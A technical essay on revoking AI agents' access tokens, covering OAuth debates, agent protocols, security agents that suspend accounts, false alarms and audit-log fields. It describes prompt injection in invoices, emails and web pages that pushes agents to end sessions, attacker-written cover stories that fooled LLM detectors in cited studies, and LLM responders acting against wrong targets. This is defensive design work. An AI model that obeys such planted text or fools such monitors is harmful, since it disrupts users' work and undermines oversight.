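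The server could meet Lodderstedt's objection by requiring the same proof for revocation. The harness would sign the revocation request with the token's private key, which a thief with only a copy of the token couldn't do. The harness could still discard its client credentials early, as Papegaaij wanted. Planted text could still steer the agent into requesting revocation, since the harness would sign that request too.

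Dick Hardt, who wrote the 2012 OAuth framework, objected on principle in the 2021 discussion. He argued that an access token represents permission to reach a resource, not to manage tokens, and that applications have client credentials for managing tokens. He added that existing systems rely on this separation. Papegaaij's tool could access the client credentials when it needed them, and Papegaaij was free to depart from the standard in his own software.

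Hardt's distinction is useful to anyone who approves an agent's access. If Dana grants a token for reading invoices, nothing in that description suggests that its holder can also end the session. But the distinction doesn't explain what harm a program would do by giving up its own access. Papegaaij was asking for permission to discard one token, a much smaller power than managing tokens in general.

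Warren Parad saw a conflict between letting users revoke tokens directly at the authorization server and preventing applications from revoking tokens without the user's permission. An application could do the latter if another application passed it a token. He concluded that the standard should keep the identity check and that users should have a separate way to revoke.

Papegaaij answered that the endpoint was never meant for users, and that an application shouldn't share a token with a party it doesn't trust. That is reasonable advice for ordinary applications, but agents share credentials more freely. De Campos and Engida treat a sub-agent as part of its parent, with the same credentials. If Dana's agent worked this way and its sub-agent could revoke the shared token, an instruction hidden in one invoice could stop the whole run. Parad's objection is therefore stronger for agents than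 for the tools he and Papegaaij were discussing.

### Erratum 6663

Papegaaij's 2021 messages were part of a discussion about a proposed correction to the standard. Narayanan (2021), in *RFC Errata*, argued that an application shouldn't have to authenticate itself to revoke a token. Under his wording, the application would send a valid access token to show its authority. The server would check that this token had not expired or been revoked, and that it came from the same grant as the token to be revoked.

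Narayanan's best point is about applications that can't keep a secret, such as programs that run in a browser or on a user's laptop. The standard requires an identifier from them, but that identifier isn't private. Another participant accepted that it therefore doesn't really protect the endpoint, but didn't think this made the standard wrong. Many agents run on laptops, so the existing rule for them is close to Papegaaij's.

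The proposed wording has a practical drawback. Suppose Dana's harness uses five-minute access tokens and has been idle for ten minutes. Its access token has expired, so to revoke its refresh token, it would first have to use that token to get a new access token, and then revoke both.

Justin Richer, another OAuth specialist, opposed the change because he regards revocation as a function of the authorization server, which already knows the client. Lodderstedt replied that an erratum can fix typing errors and ambiguities, but changing a standard's security assumptions requires a new standard. In May 2026, nearly five years after Narayanan submitted it, the erratum still had the status "Reported", which means nobody had verified or rejected it.

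### What the agent protocols require

Current agent protocols are similarly divided. Agentries' *Auth API*, the documentation of a registry for AI agents, comes closest to Papegaaij's position. An agent needs only its current access token to revoke that token or all its others. Someone who stole that token could therefore log the agent out everywhere. The agent could recover by signing a new message with its private key, which the thief wouldn't have.

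Kavian's draft follows Hardt's principle. A service gives the agent a session credential for ordinary requests, but must not accept it for revocation. To revoke credentials, the agent instead signs a statement with its identity key. The statement names the agent, the service and the operation "revoke". The service must refuse the statement if its lifetime exceeds five minutes or if it has been used before. By default, the request revokes every credential of the type it names, but an option revokes credentials of all types.

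A thief who has only the session credential therefore can't cut the agent off. However, the identity key must be available whenever the agent revokes its session. Kavian allows a separate operator to hold the key or do the signing, so a company could have that operator check each request first. Without that check, planted text can still trigger a revocation if the model can call the revoke command.

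De Campos and Engida split revocation between two identities. The agent asks to be revoked, and the client, the program that manages its keys, sends the request with one of the host's credentials. The client's role is much like a harness's, so it isn't an independent judge. Somebody could program it to refuse suspicious requests, but the protocol presents it as acting on the agent's behalf.

WorkOS, which sells login services, says a service that accepts agents should at minimum have an endpoint, based on the 2013 standard, where agents can request revocation. It says the service should also accept signed security events from the agent's provider, so that access can end without the agent's cooperation.

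| Design | What ends the agent's own access | How the agent can get access again |
|---|---|---|
| Agentries | Its current access token | It signs a new login message |
| Kavian | A statement signed with its identity key | It requests a new credential under the same enrolment |
| De Campos and Engida | A credential belonging to its host | The host registers a new agent |
| WorkOS | A request under the 2013 standard | It exchanges its identity statement for a new token |

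In any of these designs, an agent that revokes its own session may regain access within seconds. A mistaken logout therefore causes little disruption, but a company can't rely on self-revocation as a lasting block, and limits that reset with each session become a more serious problem.

Other designs require another party's credential. OwnID's *Revoke an agent* describes a command that needs an administrator's token, and Chen and Su's proposed command also seems meant for an operator. These commands are for someone who wants to stop an agent, and an agent that has finished its work would have to find an administrator to use them. A company that offered no other way to revoke would probably end up with the abandoned tokens that Papegaaij predicted.

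### Reporting that the work is done

The rule is mostly meant to prevent problems that arise after the token stops working: lost evidence, reset limits and unfinished payments. Papegaaij argues that a token shouldn't stay valid when nobody needs it. A company can largely address both concerns by letting the agent relinquish its access instead of revoking it. The agent or its harness reports that it has finished, and a service outside the agent closes the session.

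Suppose Dana's invoice run ends at 03:10. The process could work like this:

1. The harness sends a report that names the task and stops using its token.
2. The closing service checks for queued payments, reserved money and any instruction from an investigator to keep the session open.
3. If it finds nothing, it revokes the tokens. If it finds unfinished work, it assigns the work to a person or another agent first.
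4. It keeps the record of the session, including the number of payments and any warnings.
5. When the harness next asks for a session, the service decides whether to allow one and carries the old totals forward.

Parts of what an agent would need to revoke its own session already exist. Kavian's rule on repeated enrolment preserves an agent's history. GDP Labs leaves the command to reactivate a suspended agent out of its ordinary interface so that nobody can restore access by accident. Separating revocation from reactivation in the same way would let an agent give up access without being able to restore it.

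This arrangement differs from self-revocation only if the service can delay a closure, keep the totals and refuse a renewal. If the service acts on every report at once and opens a new session whenever the harness requests one, the result is the same as self-revocation. The service is also another component that may fail. If it is down at 03:10, the tokens remain valid, so they should still have short lifetimes and the harness should retry its report.

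Reporting should be as easy as Papegaaij wanted revoking to be. The service could accept a report from anyone who presents the token and, if the token is sender-constrained, proves they hold the private key. The service doesn't need the client credentials, because a false report would still have to pass its checks to close the session.

For a simple agent, the clean-up that Lodderstedt and colleagues designed may be enough. The harness sends the token to the revocation endpoint whenever a run ends, and the model has no control over this. This is partly to avoid leaving the user with a working grant she has forgotten about. For nightly runs, the company could have the server revoke only the tokens and keep the grant, so that Dana wouldn't have to approve the agent again every morning. The company would also have to set the server to keep the session record and attach any limits to the grant.

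The main difference between the revocation endpoint and a separate closing service is that the endpoint has to invalidate the token immediately. The request contains the token and perhaps a hint about its type, but not the state of the task, so the harness has to check for unfinished payments before sending it. That works if the harness has a record of everything the agent started. A closing service is more useful when the agent has used several providers or started sub-agents.

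### Four cases

The simplest case is a task that ends normally. The agent has paid all 50 invoices and nothing is in the queue. If a rule also stopped the harness from revoking tokens, the access token would last until it expired and the refresh token might last for weeks. Either clean-up by the harness or a report to the closing service removes both tokens. The choice between them makes little difference as long as the limits and records survive.

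A rule against self-revocation looks hardest to defend when the agent finds its own token in a log file that outsiders can read. GitHub lets anyone who finds an exposed token revoke it, so it would be odd if the agent that owned the token couldn't. If the agent can only report the leak to an administrator who takes ten minutes to act, a thief making four requests a second could make 2,400 requests in that time. An automatic service that revokes the token within two seconds would be nearly as good as letting the agent do it.

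The agent also needs a replacement token to finish its work. According to the *Agents API* documentation for MachineAuth, a small login project, an agent can replace its own credentials using only its access token, while replacing those of a named agent requires an administrator. This is convenient, but if the access token leaks, a thief could request the replacement first and perhaps lock out the real agent. Kavian's approach is safer because the agent uses its identity key both to revoke the leaked credential and to request a new one.

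The third agent reports that it has finished while it is under investigation. Administrators have removed its permission to make payments and are watching what it does. If the agent could revoke its own session, the server might discard session data that the administrators need. With a closing service, they can keep the record and block any new session until they finish investigating. The service should send the same acknowledgement whether or not there is an investigation, so that its reply doesn't alert an attacker who controls the agent. These measures don't make the agent keep working, so the administrators may still not learn where its instructions came from.

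A supplier's web page could also contain text saying that the agent's session is unsafe and that it must log out. If the agent can revoke its own session, that text can stop the invoice run. If the agent can only report this, the service that closes sessions finds that 40 invoices are still unpaid, keeps the session open and alerts someone.

This report may look exactly like the one from the agent with the leaked token, with the same claim that the session is no longer safe. The service shouldn't have to decide whether the claim is true. It can revoke the current token, issue a new one to the harness under the same session, and leave the limits unchanged. This disables the thief's copy if the leak was real, and loses the company only a second or two if the web page made it up. The service should also limit how often it does this, or a page that the agent keeps rereading could interrupt the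 run repeatedly.

None of this helps if the agent works in Dana's browser, where it could follow the page's instruction by clicking her ordinary sign-out button.

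## Agents that could revoke other agents' or people's sessions

If Dana's agent ends its own session by mistake, it mostly just interrupts one invoice run, but ending somebody else's session can stop work that it has no information about. The case for letting an agent end others' sessions depends on its relationship to the target. The target may be an equal that Dana's agent neither created nor supervises, such as the travel-booking agent, or a sub-agent that Dana's agent created. In a third case, the agent ending sessions is a security agent that the company set up to watch other agents and people's accounts and stop attacks.

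### Agents of equal standing

Suppose the accounts department has 20 agents and 15 employees. On the last working day of the month, the agent that maintains supplier records opens an email containing a planted notice that says the department's credentials have leaked and every session must end. The agent is allowed to revoke any number of sessions in the department. At 09:00 it sends one request, and the server ends all 35. The employees can log in again within minutes, but an administrator has to check and restore each agent after logging in again herself. At six minutes per agent, the last one returns at about 11:00.

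If the agent could revoke only one session, the same email would leave the department without one agent for six minutes. The limit has to apply over a period of time, not just to each request, because an agent allowed one target per request could still end all 35 sessions in under nine seconds by making four requests a second.

A limit of one also doesn't prevent the worst mistakes, because whoever wrote the email can choose the target. The target might be the session of the administrator investigating the attack, or of an agent that compares each payment with its approval. If the payment service keeps paying while that agent is off, revoking that one session could do more harm than stopping the whole department for a morning. The service should therefore hold payments whenever the agent isn't running.

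The company gets little in return for these risks. An agent may be the first to notice that another agent is misbehaving, for example if Dana's agent starts receiving purchase orders for goods nobody uses. But it can report this to a service that decides what to do, which need only add a few seconds. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a specification for deciding which agent actions to allow, applies a similar principle by enforcing policy separately for each agent, so a compromised agent can't change how the system treats the others. A ban on revocation between equals therefore seems right. If one agent's reports about others prove reliable, the company can make it a security agent, with the limits that role needs.

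### Parents and the sub-agents they create

A parent agent has a better claim to revoke its sub-agents' tokens, because their authority comes from its own. In the holiday example, Subramanian and Sengupta have the coordinator revoke its sub-agents' tokens whenever the traveller revises the plan, then issue new ones with the new limits. If the coordinator had to wait for an administrator each time, developers would probably give sub-agents broader tokens that needed fewer changes. Letting a parent revoke tokens also adds little danger, since a misled parent can already stop its sub-agents' work by assigning them nothing.

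This argument supports a right to withdraw the authority that the parent passed on, but not a right to end the sub-agent altogether. The sub-agent may also work for somebody else, as the invoice reader that Dana shares with Omar does. *VERA* (2026), a design for revocation across several organisations, requires a revocation to name the delegation being withdrawn. It also requires a sub-agent with another valid source of authority to stay active.

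*VERA* also requires the system to handle simultaneous revocations together. Suppose Dana's agent and Omar's agent both withdraw their delegations to the invoice reader at 17:00. If the server checks each request against the records from 16:59, it finds each time that the other delegation is still in place, so it leaves the invoice reader running with no authority. The server can avoid this by considering both requests at once, or by updating its records after the first.

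A parent agent can also be compromised. Surapani and colleagues don't treat the agent that plans and assigns work as inherently trusted, and they place it below the user and the company that deploys it. Suppose an attacker hijacks Dana's agent, which has a sub-agent that checks whether a supplier's bank details have changed. The hijacked agent could revoke the checker and create a replacement with instructions to accept every change, because a parent is allowed to do both. The company should instead create the checker itself, under a separate grant that Dana's agent can't revoke.

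A hijacked parent agent might also keep its sub-agents running when the company wants them stopped, so the parent should never be the only party that can revoke their sessions.

### Why security agents might act alone

A security agent needs some power over others to do its job, but it is less clear whether it should use that power before a person agrees. The main argument for letting it act first is speed, since attacks such as the five-minute intrusion Microsoft reported leave little time for anyone to read an alert. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a compromise spreads from agent to agent faster than people can respond. Revoking the agents' credentials, along with measures such as isolating their machines, can stop the spread before anyone understands what started it.

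Some security products already disable accounts or revoke sessions automatically. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption feature combines signals from email, devices and logins, and disables accounts that an attacker appears to be using. Expel, which monitors its customers' security, offers an automatic response for cloud accounts. It lists four Microsoft Graph calls, which look up the user, disable the account, revoke its sign-in sessions and revoke its refresh tokens.

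Hardware may act faster still. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), NVIDIA says its Sentry design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted boundary. Sentry runs separately from the agent's host machine, so an agent that took over that machine wouldn't automatically control Sentry. However, quarantine doesn't revoke the agent's token, so a stolen copy might still work elsewhere.

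*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared automatic and human responses to 73 attacks in a simulated company network. In one arrangement, a person reviewed every alert. In the other, a language model judged the alerts, and the system isolated the target at once if the model was at least 80% confident of an attack. Alerts that the model judged harmless were closed, and people reviewed the rest.

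| | A person reviews every alert | The system acts on the model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

Automation was about three times as fast but contained roughly half as many attacks, partly because the model dismissed real ones as harmless. The median time covers only the attacks that each arrangement contained, so it makes automation look better than it was. These results are a reason not to let the model close alerts unsupervised, but a company could let a security agent suspend its targets immediately and still have people review everything else.

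### False alarms

In Canale's simulation, the automatic system took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless targets. Requiring 95% confidence reduced this to 14 actions, of which an average of 1.3, or about one in eleven, were still mistakes. One kind of mistake was isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Emergency work often involves unusual access at unusual hours, so a security agent may be most likely to lock out responders when the company needs them.

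Microsoft claims a much lower error rate for Defender, with a confidence level of at least 99% for containment actions, based on its own production data. It uses "confidence" to mean precision, the share of detections that are real attacks. If Defender disabled 200 accounts in a year, a company could expect up to two mistakes. Precision doesn't measure how many attacks Defender missed.

General-purpose language models did far worse in a test in *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026). Four models responded to simulated attacks in 40 runs each, and could isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user's account. Depending on the model, between 45% and 82.5% of runs included at least one action against the wrong target. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often acted against harmless targets as well. They took most actions without first looking at trusted evidence about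 the target.

These percentages count runs, so they aren't directly comparable with Microsoft's 99%. Barnes also reports about 0.43 wrong actions for every right one, so roughly 70% of actions were correct. The instructions listed every containment tool, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Newer models may also show more restraint. But the results are a good reason not to give a general-purpose model the power to revoke sessions just because it is good at spotting attacks.

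A busy agent may also look like an attack. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a security system that starts an investigation when one computer makes more than 25 logins in ten seconds. If Dana's agent logged in again for each of its four requests a second, it would cross that threshold in under seven seconds.

One automated system can also set off another. On 18 April 2025, Microsoft found that it had been logging some users' refresh tokens by mistake, and it invalidated them as a precaution. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) reports that Microsoft then inadvertently generated false alerts about compromised credentials, while administrators at several organisations reported mass lockouts. One user saw an error code for a conditional access policy, a rule that decides who may log in. It therefore seems likely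 that the lockouts happened because such rules treated the alerts as real, not because Microsoft revoked the tokens, although Microsoft gave users differing explanations.

### Misleading the detector

An attacker could use planted text to make a company's own security agent stop the wrong target, such as a checker or an administrator. Barnes planted such text in the logs and emails that the models had to read. Crude commands to ignore instructions rarely worked, but text written to suit the situation influenced the models' actions in 15% to 25% of runs.

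The attacker can also try to make a real attack look harmless. Canale had a second language model write text into fields that an attacker controls, such as a program's name or the stated reason for emergency access. This second model received only the security model's verdict and could try again. Within eight attempts, it got one security model to dismiss 56% of the attacks that the security model had previously caught. A stronger security model, Gemini 4, dismissed 17% within four attempts. The successful texts were plausible cover stories, such as routine maintenance with a ticket number, so a filter that looks for commands wouldn't catch them.

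Canale then added a fixed rule that let the model dismiss an alert only if the model was at least 90% confident and the alert's separately calculated risk score was below 0.9. This reduced the attacker's success rate to 30% and 8%. The rule helped because part of the decision no longer depended on the model the attacker was trying to fool.

### What each safeguard costs in time

A company can limit a security agent in several ways. The times below are counted from when the agent decides it has found an attack, if someone on call answers in five minutes. They exclude the enforcement delay.

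| Safeguard | Delay before the command | What a false alarm can do |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | 5 minutes, or hours if nobody is on call | Waste the reviewer's time |
| A fixed rule approves each action | Under a second | Stop any target the rule allows |
| Suspension instead of revocation | None | Stop the target until somebody lifts the block |
| A cap of three targets every ten minutes | None for the first three, 5 minutes for the rest | Stop three targets |
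| Protected accounts | 5 minutes for those accounts | Stop only unprotected targets |

Human approval is faster when somebody is waiting for the request. In SENTINEL-RL, a language model explains the recommended action and a second one checks the evidence, but the system changes nothing until a person clicks to approve. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds from detection to approval, which suggests that the approver was already at the screen. That leaves little time to question the recommendation. Canale's median of 28.7 minutes takes reviewers' working hours into account. At four requests a second, Dana's agent could make about 25 requests in the shorter time and almost 6,900 in the longer.

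A company that wants human approval should check what its settings allow. In Defender, administrators can set the level of automation for groups of devices. Microsoft says that even the level called "Semi" lets attack disruption act without manual approval.

A fixed rule is much faster than a person. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes agents that investigate and write structured reports, while a separate file, the manifest, limits what each report may request. Dana's company could let its security agent request the suspension of one payment agent, but never the revocation of a person's session. The rule could also require two independent kinds of evidence, as SENTINEL-RL does before its system can reach a verdict. The rule shouldn't rely mainly on the model's stated confidence, because some of the models that Canale trained reported 90% confidence in every answer, including the wrong ones.

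Suspension doesn't delay the response, but it is only useful if the company can fully reverse it. Microsoft says security teams can undo every automatic action in Defender. One of these actions blocks a suspicious user on protected devices for a limited time without disabling the account. Expel's sequence is harder to reverse, because re-enabling the account doesn't restore the revoked sessions and refresh tokens. If Dana's agent depended on one of them, she would have to approve the agent again. A better first response would be for the services to refuse the agent's tokens temporarily and leave the grant in place.

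### Caps and protected accounts

As with the limit on administrators' revocations, reaching the cap should trigger a request for approval to exceed it. Suppose an attacker compromises 30 agents and the security agent may suspend three every ten minutes. Without approval to suspend more, it would take 90 minutes to reach the last three. Even if somebody approves the other 27 suspensions within five minutes, those agents could make up to 32,400 requests in total before then. An attacker might also use up the cap beforehand by triggering three false alarms.

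*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) sets budgets of this kind for automated defenders in a simulator. In each run, a defender may restore at most 50 systems and take at most ten actions without clear evidence of an attack. The paper describes these numbers as test settings that a real company would replace with its own, and calls for an escalation path when a budget runs out. A company would find the second budget harder to apply, because it often learns that an action was mistaken only after a review. Chen and Su include an error code for callers who exceed a rate limit, but they don't say whether the server should count requests or the agents that each request stops.

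Protected accounts are ones that no automated system may disable. They could include the emergency administrator, the people on call and the agent that checks payments. Microsoft lets a security administrator exclude user accounts from attack disruption, but advises against it because exclusions make the protection less effective. An attacker who takes over a protected account can keep using it until a person responds, so there should be few protected accounts, and they should have the strongest login checks.

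The protection also has to cover every automated caller. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* warns that the exclusions don't apply to responses triggered by custom detections, which are rules that customers write. An administrator on the exclusion list could therefore still lose access because of a colleague's rule. The authorization server is a better place to enforce the list, since every revocation request has to pass through it.

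Someone who can edit the list can also remove its protection. Microsoft is previewing a stricter option for critical machines, such as the servers that control logins. The customer chooses which remote responses to allow when it installs Defender, and nobody can change that choice afterwards. This guards against a compromised administrator, but the customer can't simply turn on a forbidden response if it needs one during an attack.

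The security agent shouldn't be able to edit the list or raise its own cap either. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends that the mechanisms for stopping an agent under evaluation use identities and infrastructure that the agent can't reach. The same precaution makes sense for a security agent, because somebody must be able to stop it if it goes wrong. If a company has two security agents monitoring each other, a false alarm from one could disable the other, so each should be a protected account that only a person can stop.

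## What the log of a revocation should record

Suppose that at 17:00 on a Thursday an administrator called Ruth stops Dana's accounts-payable agent and the sub-agent that reads its invoices. On Monday, Dana's manager asks why nobody paid Friday's invoices, and the bank asks which of Thursday's payments were genuine. An investigator has to answer both questions from the log, so the log should record who ordered the revocation and by what authority, what it covered and why, when it took effect, and what the agents did with their tokens before and after. If the company didn't record these things at the time, the investigator may be unable to reconstruct them.

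### From questions to fields

The log should record which caller sent the revocation request, the credential it used, and the person behind it. Ruth clicked a button in an admin console, so the caller that the authorization server saw was the console. If a monitoring rule had ordered the revocation, the log would need to include the rule's name and version and the alert that triggered it, because somebody may have changed the rule by Monday.

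Permissions change too, so the log should record the permission Ruth held at 17:00 and how she had logged in. Zhu and colleagues recommend a similar record in OpenPort. When an agent requests a payment or another change, the server saves a copy of the policy then in force, so that a reviewer can later see which rules the system was applying.

The record should identify the target by session, grant and principal (the person the agent was acting for) as well as by the agent's name. The name alone doesn't show whose work stopped, because the sub-agent also reads invoices for Dana's colleague Omar. The record should also show the scope of the revocation and how many levels of sub-agents it covered. It should give the reason as both a code and text. The company can use the codes to count how many agents it stopped for suspected hijacking last year, and the text gives the details of this case.

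The time needs the most care. The server should record when Ruth sent the request, when the server accepted it, and when each service confirmed that it was refusing the tokens. The record should also include, from each service's log, the last time the service accepted the tokens and the first time it refused them. Enforcement must have begun between those two times. The record also needs a request identifier to link entries in different logs, a result for each target, and any failures.

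### What the existing formats include

Chen and Su list missing audit information as a defect of the 2013 revocation standard, which has no field for the operator or the reason. Their draft adds both. OpenPort defines a log entry for every decision. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) defines the message that notifies other services of a revoked session. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025) didn't design that message as a log entry, but a service that receives it may have little else to store.

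| Information | Chen and Su's request and reply | CAEP's session-revoked event | OpenPort's log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person behind the request | An operator, as stated by the caller | Only a category, such as "admin" | The administrator's user ID |
| Target | An agent | A session, or a combination such as user and device | An application and its key |
| Person the agent acted for | No field | Can name the user | The user whose identity the agent worked under |
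| Reason | Code and description, both required | Optional texts for administrators and users | A code for refusals, none for why someone revoked |
| Times | One, in the reply | When the revocation occurred and when the sender issued the message | One |
| Results | One for each agent, plus a list of failures | None | One overall status |
| Refused use afterwards | No field | No field | A separate entry |

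In Chen and Su's draft, the caller fills in the operator, the network address and the request number. A program with a stolen credential could name Ruth as the operator, so the server should store all three values as claims, next to the identity and address it has checked itself. The operator in their example is "urn:user:admin:security", which looks more like a role than a person. Their server replies with a reference to a log entry, even when the request fails, but they don't define the entry's contents.

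CAEP's `initiating_entity` field can be admin, user, policy or system, but not agent. If Dana's agent ended a session with her credentials, the message would presumably show "user", and recipients couldn't tell that a program had made the choice. The field is optional, as are the reasons and the time of the revocation. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026), a draft with stricter rules for products meant to work together, requires a signature on every message and a non-empty reason for administrators, though the word "revoked" would be enough to count as a reason.

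The log needs more than one timestamp because a revocation and the message reporting it can occur at different times. In CAEP's examples, the sender issues the message 168 seconds after the revocation. These are only sample values, but an investigator who confused the two times would misjudge every request in between, or 672 requests at four a second.

NIST, the American standards institute, publishes a general catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. One of them, *AU-3 Content of Audit Records*, requires a record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where, its source, its outcome and the identity of everyone and everything involved. This is a useful minimum for any log, but it doesn't require the reason for a revocation or the authority for it, the two things Dana's manager is most likely to dispute.

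### One record, read through

The record below covers Ruth's revocation. All times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request identifier | req-20418 |
| Caller | Admin console |
| Credential | Revocation credential R-7, issued at 16:59:30 after a login with a hardware key |
| Person | Ruth, user 114 |
| Alert | 3391, from version 12 of the rule "new bank account" |
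| Authority | On-call role, which may stop one agent and its sub-agents without a second approval |
| Target | Accounts-payable agent, session S-901, grant G-52 |
| Principal | Dana, user 087 |
| Scope and depth | All tokens under grant G-52, with no limit on depth |
| Reason code | SUSPECTED_HIJACK |
| Reason text | "Two payments to a bank account that the agent added today" |
| Requested | 17:00:00.00 |
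| Accepted | 17:00:00.20 |
| Unfinished work | One payment of £4,200, due at 09:00 on Friday, now on hold |

The results differ for the two agents:

| | Agent, at the payment service | Sub-agent, at the invoice store |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Access token T-81 and refresh token T-82 | Access token T-83 |
| State before and after | Active, revoked | Active, revoked |
| Start of enforcement | 17:00:02.20, when the revocation event took effect | 17:03:30, when the token expired |
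| Last accepted use | 17:00:02.00 | 17:03:28 |
| First refused use | 17:00:02.25 | 17:03:30 |
| Uses accepted after the request | 8 | 104 |
| Failures | None | The store can't receive revocation events |

The investigator can see that Ruth acted on an alert, within the limits of her role, and that she had touched a hardware key half a minute earlier, which an agent working in her browser could hardly have done. Ruth stopped only what depended on Dana's grant, so Omar's invoices should have continued. If they didn't, the investigator knows to look for another cause.

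The payment service accepted eight requests after Ruth sent hers. If each was a payment of £4,200, they total £33,600, and the company can give the bank a list of those eight. It must still review the payments made between the time the agent added the new account and 17:00.

The sub-agent kept working for much longer, reading one invoice every two seconds until its self-contained token expired. It read 104 invoices after the order. Ruth's console may have displayed "revoked" from 17:00:00.20, but the enforcement delay for the whole revocation was three and a half minutes. Whether this matters depends on what was in those invoices and where the sub-agent sent the text. The last row also records a failure that the company can fix.

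The first refused use shows that the agent was still trying to pay after the event took effect, and that the service refused the payment. If the agent had stopped by itself at 17:00:01, there would be no refusal to record, and the server should leave that field blank. Copying in the time of acceptance would make it look as if the control had been tested and had worked.

No single system could write this record at 17:00. The payment service supplies its times a few seconds later, and the invoice store may not supply its own until that night. If logged entries can't be changed, the log has to hold several entries with the same request identifier, which a program combines for the reader. The servers' clocks also have to agree, because at four requests a second, a clock that is one second wrong puts four payments on the wrong side of the revocation. CSF Tools' *03.03*, which reproduces related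 NIST requirements, calls for timestamps that use UTC or include the offset from it, and for keeping the original order of records.

No common format exists for linking the logs of several companies. An IETF draft on audit architecture proposes that each system write its own records and pass identifying context along with the work, so that an auditor can connect a person's intention with the delegation, the authorisation and the action. Another IETF draft, on agent grants, does not require different products to store audit records in the same way.

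### A success code that proves little

If an administrator's script logs only the server's reply, the entry isn't evidence that the server revoked anything. Under the 2013 standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, the server returns the same success code, 200, for an invalid token as for a revoked one, and the client ignores any text that comes with it.

Products with more detailed replies can have the same problem. Shark's *Admin OAuth API*, the documentation for a server that issues tokens to agents, describes a command that revokes the tokens of every agent whose identifier matches a case-sensitive pattern. If Ruth types `Invoice_*` and the identifiers begin with `invoice_`, the server returns code 200 and apparently writes a log entry with the status "success", and only the count of zero in its reply shows that it revoked nothing.

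The authorization server should log each token's state before and after a revocation request. "Active, revoked" means the request revoked the token. "Revoked, revoked" means an earlier request had already revoked it, and "unknown, unknown" probably means somebody mistyped it. The server can log these states and still send the client a 200 response in every case.

### Naming a token without storing it

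Zhu and colleagues forbid tokens anywhere in the log, including in free-form error messages, where a careless developer might include the whole request. Tokens would make the log worth stealing. A revoked token is useless, but the server also logs failed requests, such as an attempt to revoke a token that the caller didn't own, and the tokens in those requests may still work.

The log can instead use an identifier that gives no access, such as T-81 in the record above. Self-contained tokens often include one. For other tokens, the server can store a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint calculated from the token. Anyone who later finds a token can hash it and look for a match, but nobody can recover a long random token from its hash. A short secret, such as a six-digit code, can be recovered, because an attacker could hash all million possible values and find the match almost at once. A keyed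 hash prevents this, because the calculation also needs a secret that the log doesn't contain.

The server must keep these identifiers after it revokes the tokens. If it deletes every trace of T-81 and someone presents that token a week later, the server can only treat it as an unknown string. OpenPort permits servers to count requests with unrecognised credentials in bulk instead of logging each one, so the attempt might only add one to a total. If the server still had the hash, it could record that someone was using a token it had revoked on Thursday. It should have a specific code for this. In OpenPort's key rotation example, a revoked key fails with "agent.token_invalid", which also covers other invalid tokens.

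### A key that several people share

Suppose Ruth and four colleagues share one administrator key. The log shows that the key was used to stop Dana's agent, but any of the five could have used it, as could a thief or an agent that found it in a script. Shark's command, for example, requires an admin key, and the documented log entry identifies the actor only as "admin". Giving a reason is optional, so a valid entry might show little more than a pattern and a count.

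Giving each administrator a separate credential solves this when administrators call the server directly. It is harder when a program calls on their behalf. In Parecki's method, the login provider's signed statement doesn't identify the administrator who clicked the button, whose name is only in the provider's own log, if anywhere. The statement does have a unique identifier, so if both systems log it, an investigator can match the two entries. Otherwise the investigator has to match them by time, which is guesswork when several people revoke tokens in the same minute.

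An emergency credential may have to be shared, because nobody knows in advance who will be available. The company can keep it in a sealed envelope or a safe that records who opened it. That record belongs with the revocation log, since the server can't identify the person who used the credential.

### Two investigations and a pair of credentials

Records of cancelled credentials can help people outside the company that keeps them, as the response to a July 2026 incident shows. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and rotated the affected credentials and tokens. The company also ran AI agents over more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials the intruder had touched, which it says took hours instead of days.

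On 20 July, while OpenAI was investigating unexpected behaviour by its own agents, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved and contacted Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already rotated two of those credentials in its own response. OpenAI says this made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

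OpenAI was right to be cautious, because two intruders can hold copies of the same credential. The case became stronger when Hugging Face reported that it had also found the hostname of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had identified. The log should therefore include addresses and account names as well as the credential's identifier.

OpenAI doesn't explain how Hugging Face checked for the match, but Hugging Face must have had some way to tell which credentials it had rotated. A record that staff "rotated several tokens" wouldn't have been enough. Companies can make such a comparison without sending each other live secrets if each hashes the credentials it has found and they compare the hashes. Keyed hashes match only if both companies use the same key, so they would need to agree on a temporary one. For long random tokens, they could use an ordinary hash instead.

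Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with outside providers' AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack commands in it. The company then used a model on its own machines, and notes that none of the credentials mentioned in the log left its systems. A company can more freely ask outsiders for help if its log contains no working credentials.

### Refused attempts and alarms

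A refused revocation request does no damage, but it may be the earliest sign that something has gone wrong. Suppose Dana's agent follows an instruction hidden in an invoice and tries to end the travel-booking agent's session. Its token doesn't permit revocation, so the server refuses. The company now knows that Dana's agent is acting on somebody else's instructions or choosing badly, and that it is still allowed to make payments.

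If the harness of Dana's agent submits the travel-booking agent's token for revocation, a refusal under the 2013 standard shows that the harness has a copy it should never have had. The company should revoke that token through its own process and find out how the copy got there.

The entry for a refusal should have the same fields as one for a successful revocation, plus the attempted target and the rule that blocked the request. The reply to the caller can be much shorter. A hijacked agent needs to learn only that the server refused, and a detailed explanation might help an attacker try something else.

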